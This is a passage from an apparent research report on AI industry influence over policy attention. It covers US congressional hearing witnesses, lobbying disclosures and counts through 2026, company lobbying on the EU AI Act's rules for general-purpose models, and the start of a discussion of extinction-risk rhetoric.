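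Companies can also narrow a subject without saying anything false. Leach cites the law professor Ari Waldman, who studied more than fifteen Senate Commerce hearings on privacy held between 2015 and 2020. At every one, technology executives presented privacy as users' control over their own data. That definition leads to consent forms and settings menus, and it leaves out whether a company should collect the data at all.

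Developers' knowledge therefore justifies inviting them, but not letting them fill half the panel at the exploratory stage. Committees can get some of the same facts from people with less at stake. The former insiders who testified at the sixth "Oversight of AI" hearing included Helen Toner, who had been on OpenAI's board, and William Saunders, who had worked on its technical staff. Federal officials who test models could also provide some of these facts, but none testified at any of the six hearings.

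An invitation also doesn't guarantee a fair hearing. *Scientists in Congress*, a conference paper by Ban, Park and You, examined how members questioned witnesses from universities and think tanks between 1997 and 2018. Members of both parties made more political speeches when questioning these witnesses, especially on polarised subjects. Republicans did so more than Democrats and asked fewer analytical questions, particularly of university researchers. If AI becomes a more partisan issue, adding academics to a panel may inform members less than it did in 2023.

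### Witnesses in 2025 and 2026

Cruz's 2016 panel included scientists as well as OpenAI's co-founder. At his May 2025 hearing on "winning the AI race", all four witnesses were executives, from OpenAI, Microsoft, the chipmaker AMD and CoreWeave, which rents out computing power. Altman, who testified for OpenAI, no longer favoured the licensing he had proposed in 2023. Dye's theory would predict the loss of scientists as a subject matures, but Cruz's purpose had also changed.

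Two weeks later, a House Energy and Commerce subcommittee held a hearing on AI regulation and American leadership. R Street Institute's *Pro-industry witnesses warn against regulatory 'squeeze' on AI innovation* lists the four witnesses. Three came from the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, the investment firm General Catalyst and R Street itself. The fourth, Amba Kak of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, was the Democrats' witness. In its memo, the majority asked how far state laws were "undermining American competitiveness" and what lawmakers could learn from Europe's "cautionary tale".

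The committee's Republicans had already attached a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation to a budget bill, and Adam Thierer, the R Street witness, supported a moratorium. The hearing's subject was broad, but the majority was building a case for a position it had taken. Thierer also testified at House hearings in April and June, on the Chinese developer DeepSeek and on the government's own use of AI, according to R Street Institute. Each time, he would count as a research witness under Ban and colleagues' categories, just as a university scientist would, so a witness's affiliation can reveal little about what a committee wanted to hear.

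Other committee chairs chose different witnesses. In September 2025 the Senate Judiciary subcommittee that examined chatbots and children heard from three parents, a psychologist and a children's advocacy group, but no AI company. In December the House Homeland Security Committee questioned an Anthropic employee about the hacking campaign that had used the company's model. The same party controlled both chambers all year, so these differences had more to do with the subject and the chair than with a general change in whom Congress was willing to hear.

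Some of the same people were still being invited in 2026. Robert Atkinson was on the panel at the April roundtable where members discussed Claude Mythos. His think tank had sent people to three of Schumer's forums, and he had attended the one on the workforce himself.

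## What lobbying disclosures show

Much of the contact between companies and Congress happens in private. The main public record of it is the lobbying disclosure, a report in which US lobbyists must list their clients, the issues they lobbied on, the bodies they contacted and the money involved. These reports can help show whether companies brought AI to officials' attention or started lobbying after officials were already interested. But many people who talk to Congress about AI don't have to file them.

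### Who has to register

The Lobbying Disclosure Act dates from 1995, and a 2007 law required more disclosures, more often, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Lobbying Registration and Disclosure*. The Secretary of the Senate and the Clerk of the House collect the reports and explain the rules in their *Lobbying Disclosure Act Guidance* (2025). They cannot enforce the law, which is the job of the US Attorney in Washington.

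A person is a lobbyist for a client if the client pays them, they contact covered officials more than once, and lobbying takes at least 20 percent of the time they spend working for that client in any three-month period. Research and planning for a meeting count towards the 20 percent. The covered officials are members of Congress and their staff, the president, the vice-president and their offices, political appointees in the agencies, and generals and admirals. Most career civil servants are not covered, so a developer can discuss test methods with NIST scientists without making a lobbying contact.

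A company that employs a lobbyist must register within 45 days if it spends more than $16,000 a quarter on lobbying. For an outside lobbying firm, the threshold is $3,500 a quarter in income from the client. Inside Political Law's *LDA's registration thresholds increase for lobbyist employers and lobbying firms* (2025) describes these limits as low and the definition of a lobbyist as relatively demanding, so the definition usually determines who registers. In one of the guidance's examples, an employee spends a quarter of her time on a bill but contacts a congressman only once. Her company does not have to register until she contacts him again two months later.

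The 20 percent test matters in AI because chief executives do so much of the lobbying themselves. An executive who visits Washington for a few days each quarter won't spend 20 percent of their working time lobbying, so no report will name them. If the company has registered because of other employees, it must include the cost of the trip in the lobbying expenses it reports. If it has no registered lobbyists, there may be no record of the trip.

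A company's absence from the records is therefore weak evidence that it did not lobby. *Corporate Stances on Societal Issues in the US* (2026) searched Senate lobbying data from 2008 to 2025 for 836 companies and did not find 185 of them. The paper infers that these companies spent no more than the threshold amounts. This is slightly too strong, because a company can spend more and still not have to register if none of its employees meets the definition of a lobbyist.

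### One report, line by line

Registered companies report within 20 days of the end of each quarter, and outside firms file a separate report for each client. Anthropic signed its *Lobbying Report* (2026) for April to June on 20 July, the last day allowed.

| Line of the form | Anthropic's entry |
|---|---|
| 8. Period | April to June 2026 |
| 13. Expenses | $1.97 million |
| 15. General issue areas | Computer industry, science, defence, health, consumer safety, energy, labour |
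| 16. Specific issues | 25 entries under "computer industry": nine general topics, one export rule, 14 bills and the federal budget |
| 17. Bodies contacted | House, Senate, White House Office, Commerce, Treasury |
| 18. Lobbyists | Seven people |

The amount, which Quartz (2026) also gives, is a good-faith estimate to the nearest $10,000. It must include what the company paid outside lobbying firms and the part of its trade association dues that funded lobbying. The outside firms report the same fees as income, so adding the two together counts that money twice. Companies can also choose between accounting methods. Those that use tax-law definitions must include spending on state lobbying and appeals to the public, so their totals look larger than those of companies using the Act's definitions.

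Companies fill in line 15 with codes from a fixed list of broad subjects such as taxes, trade and defence. The list has no code for AI, so they choose other codes and mention AI in the free text of line 16.

Anthropic's free-text entries cover military purchasing, export controls, energy, health care, jobs and "distillation", which means training one model on another's answers. Among capability areas, hacking and military uses are easy to recognise. No entry mentions biological weapons, which Dario Amodei warned the Senate about in 2023, although some of the bills may deal with them. Many entries contain only the name of a bill and the phrase "provisions related to Artificial Intelligence". Under the official guidance, each entry should make the specific issue clear without the reader having to look up the bill, which these entries do not seem to do.

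Line 17 lists no contact with the Defense Department, although the report covers the department's purchasing and the acceptable-use rules for Anthropic's models. The lobbyists may have raised these matters only with Congress and the White House. Company staff may also have discussed them with Pentagon employees who are not covered officials.

Line 18 gives no former government jobs for the seven lobbyists, because a company has to state these only when it first lists someone for a client. Anthropic (2026) disclosed such jobs for three new lobbyists in its report for January to March. One was the White House's liaison to the Senate until January 2025, another was a House member's deputy chief of staff until January 2026, and the third had once worked for the Financial Services Committee.

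Anthropic used three issue codes in its first-quarter report and seven in its second, but the increase overstates how much its lobbying broadened, because the first report had already mentioned health care, energy, jobs and children's online safety under its computer industry code. Other changes seem more substantive. The word "cybersecurity" appears only in the second report, which covers the month when Anthropic restricted Claude Mythos Preview. The second report is also the only one to list the Commerce Department, which in June imposed export controls on Anthropic that took the company's models offline, according to Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026).

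Other companies write much less. OpenAI's *Lobbying Report* (2026) for October to December 2025 covers $890,000 of spending in three issue descriptions. None is longer than eight words, and none names a bill. Companies must give bill numbers when they lobby on bills, so either OpenAI's own lobbyists discussed no particular bill that quarter or the report is incomplete.

Lobbyists may often leave bills out of their disclosure reports. Slobozhan, Ormosi and Sharma (2020), in *Which bills are lobbied?*, trained software to recognise the bills that lobbyists had named in their reports. The software classed many other bills as probably lobbied too, but it was right only 78 percent of the time, so many of these could be mistakes.

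### The counts since 2019

Lobbying disclosures have no issue code for AI, so everyone who counts AI lobbying searches the free text, and the results depend on the search terms. Public Citizen's *Generative Influence* (Tanglis and O'Grady, 2026) searched House records for artificial intelligence, autonomous vehicles, data centres and a few related terms such as "facial recognition". It counted each lobbyist once a year, even if AI was only a small part of that person's work. An earlier Public Citizen report, *Artificial Intelligence Lobbyists Descend on Washington DC* (Cheng and Tanglis, 2024), counted clients and did not search for data centres.

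OpenSecrets, a group that tracks money in politics, searched lobbying disclosures for "AI" and "artificial intelligence", according to *AI Lobby Expands*. ABC News' *The AI industry uses a light lobbying touch to educate Congress* reports that it found 460 organisations lobbying on AI in 2023, up more than 190 percent from the year before, which implies fewer than 160 in 2022. The 2024 figure comes from *AI companies upped their federal lobbying spend in 2024 amid regulatory uncertainty* (2025).

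| Year | AI lobbyists (Tanglis and O'Grady) | Share of all federal lobbyists | Clients (Cheng and Tanglis) | Organisations (OpenSecrets) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | – | – | 270 | – |
| 2020 | 1,311 | 11% | 297 | – |
| 2021 | 1,269 | 10% | 262 | – |
| 2022 | 1,332 | 11% | 272 | Under 160 |
| 2023 | 2,210 | 17% | 566 | 460 |
| 2024 | 3,101 | 24% | – | 648 |
| 2025 | 3,570 | 26% | – | – |

All the counts jumped in 2023, but by different amounts. Cheng and Tanglis's count of clients slightly more than doubled, while OpenSecrets' count nearly tripled. Cheng and Tanglis's count probably grew less because its 2022 figure was already higher, since their search terms caught companies that had lobbied on driverless cars or face recognition for years without writing "artificial intelligence".

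Counting lobbyists also understates the growth, because several clients can hire the same lobbyist. Tanglis and O'Grady also counted lobbyist-client pairs, which rose from 1,672 in 2022 to 6,110 in 2025, and the average number of clients per AI lobbyist rose from about 1.3 to 1.7.

For *AI Lobbying Soars in Washington, Among Big Firms and Upstarts* (2025), Bloomberg Government searched lobbying reports for more than 30 terms, including "big data" and "smart glasses", and added up what lobbying firms earned from every report that contained one. Its *AI Companies Spend Record Amount on Lobbying* (2026) puts the 2025 total at almost $130 million, with $37.2 million in the fourth quarter, 38 percent more than a year earlier. These figures overstate what the firms earned from AI work, because a report that mentions AI once counts in full. They also leave out companies' own lobbyists, so they understate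 the whole industry's effort.

AI developers' spending on lobbying has kept growing in 2026. According to LegiList, Anthropic's in-house spending rose from $100,000 in the first quarter of 2024 to almost $2 million in the second quarter of 2026. OpenAI spent $1.2 million in the same quarter, and Meta spent $5.99 million, almost twice as much as the other two combined. In the third quarter, OpenAI, Anthropic and the chipmaker Nvidia together spent about $7.5 million, 61 percent more than a year before, according to POGO's *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026).

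### Which industries and subjects

Most organisations that lobby on AI don't develop it. In 2023, technology companies accounted for 99 of the 566 clients that Cheng and Tanglis counted and 20 percent of the lobbyists. Finance and education each accounted for 53 clients, transport for 52, and labour unions for 12. By 2025, software and services companies had 1,448 of the 5,016 lobbyists working for business, or 29 percent, though that category excludes Meta and Google.

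Business interests hired 85 percent of AI lobbyists in 2023 and 82 percent in 2025. The US Chamber of Commerce hired the most in both years. Unions, universities and advocacy groups hired the remaining 18 percent in 2025.

The available figures for particular subjects are patchy:

| Subject or industry | What Public Citizen counted | Earlier figure | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All AI issues | Individual lobbyists | 1,332 (2022) | 3,570 |
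| Data centres | Individual lobbyists who named them | 68 (2022) | More than 400 |
| Defence companies | Pairings of lobbyist and client | 168 (2023) | 259 |
| Transport companies | Pairings of lobbyist and client | 285 (2023) | Not given |

The two defence figures come from different ways of sorting companies, so some of that increase may not be real. The transport figure is the closest to a count for driverless cars, on which the industry lobbied heavily. In 2023, 349 AI lobbyists contacted the Department of Transportation, compared with 342 for the Defense Department and 574 for the Commerce Department.

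Lobbying on data centres has grown fastest, but it mainly concerns electricity and permits rather than any particular AI capability, since companies use data centres to train and run models of every kind. Much of the other lobbying also concerns what AI companies need or what their products affect. In the first quarter of 2026, OpenAI's subjects included copyright and cloud computing, Meta and Google both lobbied on children's online safety and chips, and Nvidia lobbied on export controls, according to Axios' *Anthropic outspends OpenAI in biggest-ever lobbying quarter* (2026). Federal override of state AI rules was a dominant subject in 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *BGOV Hill Watch Live* (2026).

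None of these counts has a separate figure for language models, biology or AI that writes code. Ninety percent of the AI lobbyists in 2025 used the general term "artificial intelligence" or a variant, which could refer to any of them. Lobbying data therefore can't show whether companies gave more attention than Congress did to the capabilities that Congress examined late.

### Did lobbyists come before or after official attention?

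Lobbying does not seem to have put AI on the agenda, because it grew in the same year as official activity rather than earlier. The number of AI lobbyists was flat from 2020 to 2022, the years in which OpenAI published GPT-3 and GitHub released Copilot. It rose by 66 percent in 2023, after ChatGPT came out. Stanford HAI's count of witnesses at AI hearings rose from 18 to 131 in the same year.

Quarterly figures help show whether lobbying or hearings increased first in 2023, which annual figures can't. OpenSecrets' *Federal lobbying on artificial intelligence grows as legislative efforts stall* reports that lobbying grew through the year, with more than 350 organisations lobbying on AI by the end of September. The number of AI lobbyists who contacted the White House rose from 323 in the first quarter to 931 in the fourth, when President Biden signed his executive order on AI. Congress had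 held its first hearings on language models in March. Lobbying also kept growing after hearings levelled off, with 15 percent more AI lobbyists in 2025 than in 2024.

The leading developers did not start lobbying early either. Anthropic began federal lobbying in March 2023 and OpenAI in November 2023, according to two articles by Legis1, a political data service. By November, Sam Altman had already testified to the Senate and attended Chuck Schumer's first forum.

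Some of the growth is relabelling. Adam Kovacevich, who runs Chamber of Progress, told Bloomberg Government that if you had lobbied on technology policy, you had "probably rebranded yourself as an AI lobbyist". Between 2022 and 2025 the number of AI lobbyists rose by 2,238, but the number of all federal lobbyists rose by only 1,036, so many existing lobbyists must have added AI to their work. Some of them were probably discussing the same issues as before under a new name.

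This is good evidence that most organisations followed official attention to language models. ChatGPT probably drew in both lobbyists and lawmakers. We can't tell from the counts whether the same pattern held for driverless cars or face recognition, because they begin in 2019, years after the first hearings on both.

A count of lobbyists treats them all as equal, but a few who start early may matter more than thousands who come later. OpenAI's staff testified repeatedly from 2016, long before the company reported any lobbying. ProPublica lists Tony Samp among the law firm DLA Piper's lobbyists for OpenAI. He was the founding director of the Senate AI Caucus and a former adviser to Senator Martin Heinrich, one of the four senators who ran the 2023 forums. These connections are evidence of access but not of influence. The caucus existed before OpenAI had lobbyists, so in this case the interest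 seems to have started inside Congress.

Organizations that began lobbying on AI late can also affect which AI subjects officials pursue, even if they did not help put AI on the agenda. Much of their work in 2024 was explaining the technology. Craig Albright, the chief lobbyist of the Software Alliance, a trade group, called this "the primary thing that we do". Varun Krovi, who lobbied for the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, said such briefings build trust because the lobbyist is not asking for a vote on any bill. Lobbyists who explain what a model can do also choose which abilities to mention, and the timing of the surge is not evidence about that choice.

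### What the reports leave out

A lobbying report doesn't show which side the company took. Anthropic's report lists 14 bills, and it would look the same whether the company supported or opposed them all. POGO notes that companies' positions on regulation vary, with some favouring more oversight. It is therefore a mistake to add up their spending as if it all had one purpose, or to read a long list of safety bills as evidence of support for safety rules.

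Lobbying reports also do not divide spending by subject. Anthropic gave one total for all seven issue areas, and its entries under "computer industry" and "science" were identical. Nobody outside the company can tell whether it spent more on export controls or on children's safety. Researchers therefore cannot calculate each subject's share of attention from lobbying dollars, as they can from the number of hearings.

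Filers list the chamber or agency their lobbyists contacted, but not the member, the date or what anyone said. A single call to a junior aide and twenty meetings with a committee chair both appear as "U.S. Senate". Showing diversion requires knowing what people said and when, so these reports could at most show that a company had the opportunity.

Lobbying reports leave out some attempts to influence policy. Under the Act's own accounting method, a company that pays for advertisements urging people to call their representatives does not have to report the advertising fees. Tanglis and O'Grady describe a consulting firm, run by a former chairman of the federal energy regulator, that represents data-centre companies in a regional electricity market's rule-making process. That work doesn't appear in lobbying data. The data also exclude the more than $180 million that AI developers and investors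 gave to election groups before the 2026 midterms, according to Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026).

Research funding is the gap in lobbying disclosures that matters most for the choice of subjects. Twice a year, registered companies and lobbyists must report contributions to federal candidates and parties, payments for events that honour officials, and payments to organisations that officials control. They don't have to report an ordinary grant to a think tank or university laboratory. House rules also don't require think tank witnesses to name private American donors, so a company could fund both the research a committee reads and the institute whose scholar testifies about it without either payment appearing in the lobbying reports or the hearing record.

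## How general-purpose models entered the EU's AI Act

Companies' lobbying positions are much better documented for the European Union's AI Act than in the United States, where lobbying reports do not show what a company asked for. This is because reporters and campaigners used freedom of information requests to obtain companies' position papers and officials' notes of meetings. Many of the law's drafts are also public. The EU went from having no rules for general-purpose AI models in April 2021 to agreeing on a separate chapter about them in December 2023, and these documents show which of the changes companies had wanted.

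### A law built around intended use

The European Commission proposed the Act on 21 April 2021, almost eleven months after OpenAI published GPT-3. The proposal sorted AI systems mainly by intended use, as EU safety law already did with products. A few uses, such as scoring citizens' trustworthiness, would be illegal. Companies would have to assess the risks, check their data and document the system before selling high-risk AI, such as software that ranks job applicants. Chatbots and deepfakes would need only a notice that they were AI, and most other systems would face no new rules.

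The Commission explained that its high-risk list contained uses whose dangers had already appeared or probably soon would, which is direct evidence that it selected uses based on harm.

GPT-3 was hard to classify because it had no single intended use. One customer could build it into a game and another into software that rejected job applicants. Only the second product would be high-risk, and the customer selling it would have to meet the requirements. But that customer could not inspect OpenAI's training data, and OpenAI could not foresee every customer's product, so neither had all the information needed to comply. Most of the later argument was about how to divide the duties between them.

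The omission seems to have been partly deliberate. *The Lobbying Ghost in the Machine* (Schyns, 2023) cites minutes of Council meetings that Schyns obtained for Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate influence on EU policy. According to the minutes, the Commission initially saw no need to define general-purpose AI "as only high-risk use is regulated". This explains the Commission's position after governments raised the question, but it doesn't show what the drafters knew about GPT-3 when they wrote the proposal.

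### The Council's drafts of 2021 and 2022

Member governments take turns holding the Council's presidency for six months, and the government in charge drafts the Council's compromise texts. The Slovenian presidency was the first to mention general-purpose AI, in the Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2021) of 29 November. A new Article 52a made clear that supplying a general-purpose system would not trigger any of the Act's requirements. Anyone who then sold the system for a high-risk use would have to meet them. The presidency based its draft on Council discussions and written comments from 18 governments.

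That was 18 months after GPT-3 and 15 months before Congress held its first hearings prompted by language models. The comparison is loose, because the Slovenian definition also covered image and speech recognition. Still, Europe probably reached the subject earlier because it was already writing a law on all AI and had to decide who was responsible for a system with many uses, and the first result was an exemption.

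France took over the Council presidency in January 2022 and reversed the exemption. Its draft of 13 May, the Council of the EU's *Proposition de Règlement du Parlement européen et du Conseil* (2022), deleted Article 52a and proposed duties for developers of any general-purpose system that customers might use for a high-risk purpose. Developers would have to manage risks, check training data, document the system, provide instructions and make the system accurate and secure, and they could certify their own compliance. The draft left out the high-risk rules on keeping logs and on human oversight, which depend more on the final product.

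Two large exceptions covered small and medium-sized companies and any developer whose instructions ruled out high-risk uses, unless that developer had good reason to expect misuse. The presidency said it aimed to share responsibility fairly along the chain of companies. According to Schyns, at a meeting four days later some governments welcomed the change and others wanted general-purpose AI left out of the law.

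American companies objected. Google told the Commission that the French text "completely shifts the burden" to developers, and wrote in July that some of the requirements would be "difficult or impossible to meet in practice". That autumn Microsoft wrote to the Czech presidency that the Act needed no section on general-purpose AI, arguing that nobody could meet the high-risk rules without knowing a tool's purpose. The US government made much the same argument in a paper it sent the Czechs in September. BusinessEurope, the main European employers' federation, said that broad rules for these systems contradicted the logic of a law based on risk.

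The companies had a reasonable argument about purpose, but customers still could not inspect or repair the models they bought. Some European businesses therefore had reason to want the Act to cover developers. Sebastiano Toffaletti, who ran an association of small digital firms, told Schyns that large technology companies had asked some of its members to sign a letter against the rules. The association advised them not to, because excluding developers would leave small firms with the cost of complying.

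The Council adopted its position unanimously on 6 December 2022, six days after OpenAI released ChatGPT. Some companies had asked for general-purpose systems to be excluded from the law, but the Council kept them in and postponed the details. According to Technology's Legal Edge's *A new approach to regulating AI* (2022), the Commission would assess the effects and then specify in a later measure how the high-risk rules applied to these systems. Schyns expected this to take at least a year and a half.

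### Parliament's position after ChatGPT

The European Parliament had also been debating general-purpose AI since the summer of 2022. The Greens and the Left wanted to treat any system with undetermined uses as high-risk. The liberal group, Renew, wanted developers to meet only the rules on accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. The conservative ECR group wanted no duties for developers. In early 2023, a note in the draft said that Parliament would treat these systems separately, and Schyns thought Parliament might postpone the question as the Council had.

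In March 2023, after ChatGPT's release, Brando Benifei and Dragoș Tudorache, the two members leading Parliament's work on the Act, proposed classifying systems that wrote complex text without human oversight as high-risk. Axel Voss, a German conservative, objected that this would cover many activities that were "not risky at all". Parliament settled on a separate category, foundation models, a term it took from Stanford researchers. Corporate Europe Observatory's *Byte by byte* (2023) describes the resulting Article 28b, which was part of the position Parliament adopted on 14 June. Developers of foundation models would have to address foreseeable risks to health, safety, fundamental rights, the environment and democracy. If their models generated content, they would also have to disclose that it came from AI and summarise the copyrighted material used in training.

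*Regulation 2024/1689 of the Eur. Parl. and Council of June 13, 2024*, a legal note on the final Act, links the inclusion of these models to the rapid spread of generative AI. The dates only partly support this explanation, because general-purpose AI was already on the agenda in the French draft, more than six months before ChatGPT was released. ChatGPT seems to have forced both institutions to settle in the law itself a question they had been ready to postpone.

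Civil society groups and researchers had also pressed for inclusion. By mid-January 2023, the European consumer organisation BEUC had had 18 recorded meetings on AI with members of Parliament, second only to Google's 28. In April, more than fifty AI experts and organisations, including the computer scientist Timnit Gebru, publicly argued that the Act should cover general-purpose AI. They warned that developers could otherwise escape responsibility with a standard disclaimer, which is close to what the French exception would have allowed.

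### France, Germany and Italy in late 2023

Parliament, the Council and the Commission then negotiated the final text in closed meetings called trilogues. By October they were considering lighter rules for most foundation models and stricter ones for the most capable. In November France, Germany and Italy opposed binding rules for foundation models and proposed that developers regulate themselves through codes of conduct.

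Eighteen months earlier, France had written the first duties for these developers. Since then, three researchers had founded Mistral AI in Paris, and Cédric O, the minister for digital affairs until 2022, had become its adviser and then its main lobbyist. According to Corporate Europe Observatory (2024), O had said as a minister that "we need more regulation", but he now argued that the proposed rules would prevent Europe from developing its own language models. Mistral and another start-up, Dust, dined with President Macron. Dust's founder wrote afterwards that he had said something one week and seen Macron announce it the next.

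In Germany, the start-up Aleph Alpha had 12 meetings with ministers and state secretaries between June and November 2023. The company argued in its papers for regulating only the applications of AI models, and the German government took up this argument.

This is better evidence of influence than anything in the American lobbying reports, because it shows what the companies wanted, whom they met and how a government's position changed afterwards. It still doesn't isolate the effect of the companies' lobbying. ChatGPT had also led many politicians to believe that Europe was falling behind, and a German ministry memo from April 2023 already recommended a more visible role in AI because of the press coverage. France might have defended a promising national company even without lobbying.

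As a compromise, the Spanish presidency proposed documentation and copyright duties for all general-purpose models, and further duties for those with "systemic risk", meaning possible serious harm across the EU (Council of the EU, *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council*, 28 November 2023). The draft presumed that a model had the most advanced capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁶ operations. It treated having at least 10,000 business users in the EU as a separate sign of wide reach. A few days later, France, Germany and Italy still did not support this approach, according to Agence Europe's *'AI Act', Spanish Presidency of EU Council fine-tunes its compromise*.

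Negotiators reached a deal in December after about 36 hours of talks. Every developer of a general-purpose model must document it, give information to companies that build on it, have a policy for complying with copyright law and publish a summary of the training content. Open-source developers are exempt from some of these requirements. Developers of models with systemic risk must also test them, reduce serious risks, report incidents and protect the models from theft.

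The final law presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the threshold in the November draft. The smallest computing cluster that owners had to report under Biden's executive order would take 11.6 days to reach the draft's 10²⁶ operations and about 28 hours to reach 10²⁵.

It is unclear who proposed the lower figure, but it moved the law away from what the three governments wanted. Corporate Europe Observatory still called the deal a major victory for large technology companies, because most of the binding duties Parliament had proposed were gone and only GPT-4 then met the threshold. The group is right that the duty to reduce risks became much narrower, but its claim that only transparency rules remained is true of ordinary models and not of the most powerful ones. Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, called the final Act "perfectly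 manageable".

### What companies asked for and what they got

The main public record of lobbying in Brussels is the EU transparency register, where organisations that lobby EU institutions list their interests, clients and yearly spending. Senior Commission officials may meet only registered lobbyists and must publish records of those meetings. Unlike American lobbying reports, these records include the date of the meeting and the names of the people or offices involved.

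Schyns counted 1,012 meetings on AI that members of Parliament had recorded by mid-January 2023. Companies and trade associations accounted for 56 percent, and civil society and researchers for 13 percent each. Most members could still choose whether to report meetings, and their assistants, who often drafted the amendments, did not have to report theirs. The Council, where governments repeatedly changed the text, was even less open because its diplomats did not have to declare meetings.

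Access to the Commission was more lopsided. In November 2023, Corporate Europe Observatory reported that senior officials had held 97 meetings on AI that year, 84 with industry, 12 with civil society and one with researchers. Industry's share was 87 percent by that count, although the group later gave 78 percent for 2023. Meeting counts don't show which arguments persuaded officials.

The position papers are more useful because readers can compare them with the law. *OpenAI Lobbied the E.U. to Water Down AI Regulation* (Perrigo, 2023), a TIME magazine article, published a seven-page paper that OpenAI had sent to Commission and Council officials in September 2022. OpenAI argued that "By itself, GPT-3 is not a high-risk system" and that its own safety measures already reduced the risks. It also opposed an amendment that would have classified systems as high-risk if they produced text or images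 that people could mistake for human work.

Parliament's June 2023 text did not contain that amendment. "They got what they asked for", said Sarah Chander of European Digital Rights, a network of campaign groups. The text was only Parliament's negotiating position, though Perrigo's article presents it as final. Six more months of talks followed, so the table compares requests with the Act as adopted in 2024.

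| Who asked | Request | Result in the final Act |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2022 | Do not treat general-purpose systems as high-risk by default | Granted |
| OpenAI, 2022 | Do not make systems high-risk for producing human-like text or images | Granted; labelling rules apply instead |
| OpenAI, 2022 | Exempt minor tasks in education and hiring, such as drafting exam questions | Partly granted, for tasks that do not materially affect decisions |
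| Microsoft, 2022 | Have no section on general-purpose AI | Refused |
| Microsoft, 2023 | Remove references to independent experts | Granted; developers may test their own models |
| Google and Microsoft, 2023 | Drop disclosure of copyrighted training material | Refused; developers must publish a summary of training content |
| Google and Microsoft, 2023 | Limit disclosure rules to images, audio and video, or to deepfakes | Refused; chatbots and text are covered |
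| Google and Meta, 2023 | Drop reporting of environmental impact | Partly granted; developers must document energy use |
| Google, 2023 | Reject a separate tier for advanced models | Refused |
| Aleph Alpha, 2023 | Regulate applications only | Refused |

Companies got three of these ten requests in full and two in part. Avoiding the high-risk label was probably worth more to OpenAI than several of the other requests combined. Getting what they asked for doesn't prove that the companies' requests caused the result. Voss and others in Parliament had their own objections to a blanket high-risk label, and the label fitted badly with a law based on intended use.

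OpenAI's paper was eight months old when Sam Altman proposed licensing to the US Senate in May 2023, which weakens the contrast some draw between the paper and his public calls for regulation. His warning that month that OpenAI might "cease operating" in Europe if it could not comply with the Act is better evidence of a gap between the two positions, though he soon withdrew it.

Corporate Europe Observatory also accuses Microsoft of having inside knowledge of the talks. In a paper dated 13 October 2023, the company asked for rules covering only the most capable models, four days before the press reported that negotiators were considering separate tiers. But between 4 and 12 October, the presidency of the Council of the EU had consulted all the national delegations about possible compromises, according to a Council note of 17 October. Microsoft could therefore have learned of the idea from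 any of 27 governments. The timing shows that Microsoft had good access, which a small campaign group would struggle to match, but not that it suggested the idea.

The Council and Parliament spent more and more time on general-purpose models from 2021 to 2023, while the companies lobbied to change what the law would require. The lobbying may have affected the rules, but it did not divert officials' attention from these models.

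### The code of practice and the Digital Omnibus

The Act left much of the detail to a code of practice, a voluntary document that developers can follow to show they comply. Lobbying then moved to the code. In a confidential paper in early 2025, Meta complained that the second draft was "regulatory overreach", according to Corporate Europe Observatory's *Coded for Privileged Access*. *Big Tech watered down AI Code of Practice* (Kroet, 2025) reported that the US government also sent the Commission a letter opposing the code.

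By early July 2025, dozens of European start-ups had called for a pause in enforcing the Act, according to the news site BeBeez. A coalition that included Mistral, Siemens Energy and Mercedes-Benz added its own letter. The Commission published the finished code of practice that month anyway. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft signed it, and Meta refused. The duties for new general-purpose models began on 2 August 2025.

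Those pressing for delay had more success with other parts of the law. In November 2025 the Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, which would postpone the rules for high-risk systems from August 2026 to as late as December 2027 for many uses. Parliament adopted it in June 2026. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, argues that the Omnibus mostly delayed the rules and left the Act's excessive demands on high-risk systems in place.

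Lawmakers also used the Omnibus to add a narrow ban on AI that generates sexual deepfakes or child sexual abuse material. An April note from the Council of the EU (2026) records its agreement with Parliament on the ban. As in Congress, lawmakers agreed on this harm even though they disagreed about much else in AI policy.

The Omnibus delayed the high-risk rules, which the Commission had written in 2021 for harms it could already identify. The main duties for general-purpose models, which the Commission had left out of its proposal, took effect on time and so applied first. Gstrein, Haleem and Zwitter (2024), in *General-purpose AI regulation and the European Union AI Act*, call the Act's treatment of these models a shift from reactive to proactive governance, but question whether the EU can enforce it.

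The Commission gained its enforcement powers on 2 August 2026. It can now evaluate models, restrict their sale and fine developers up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). The unit responsible for evaluations had 36 staff at the time (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). The first formal requests to developers date from 24 August (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). By October the Commission faced criticism over the pace of enforcement and the resources devoted to it (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*).

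## Did talk of extinction risk draw attention from present harms?

In 2023, while European negotiators were arguing about foundation models, some of the best-known people in AI were warning that the technology could wipe out humanity. On 30 May the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, published a statement that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of neural networks, signed it, as did Sam Altman and Dario Amodei. Many researchers who worked on bias and surveillance thought such warnings would draw officials' attention away from harm AI was already causing.

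### The claim and its converse

In *Attention on AI X-Risk Likely Hasn't Distracted from Current Harms from AI*, Grunewald (2023) collected nine statements from June to November 2023 expressing the worry that talk of extinction risk draws attention from present harms. Meredith Whittaker, the president of the messaging service Signal, called the warnings a "ghost story" that was hijacking attention from the problem regulation had to solve. Joy Buolamwini, who had tested commercial face-analysis systems, said that putting hypothetical harms first "shifts the flow of valuable resources and legislative attention". *Nature*'s editors wrote that talk of AI destroying humanity "plays into the tech companies' agenda". Alex Hanna and Emily Bender wrote in *Scientific American* that AI companies' research reports "misdirect regulatory attention to imaginary scenarios".

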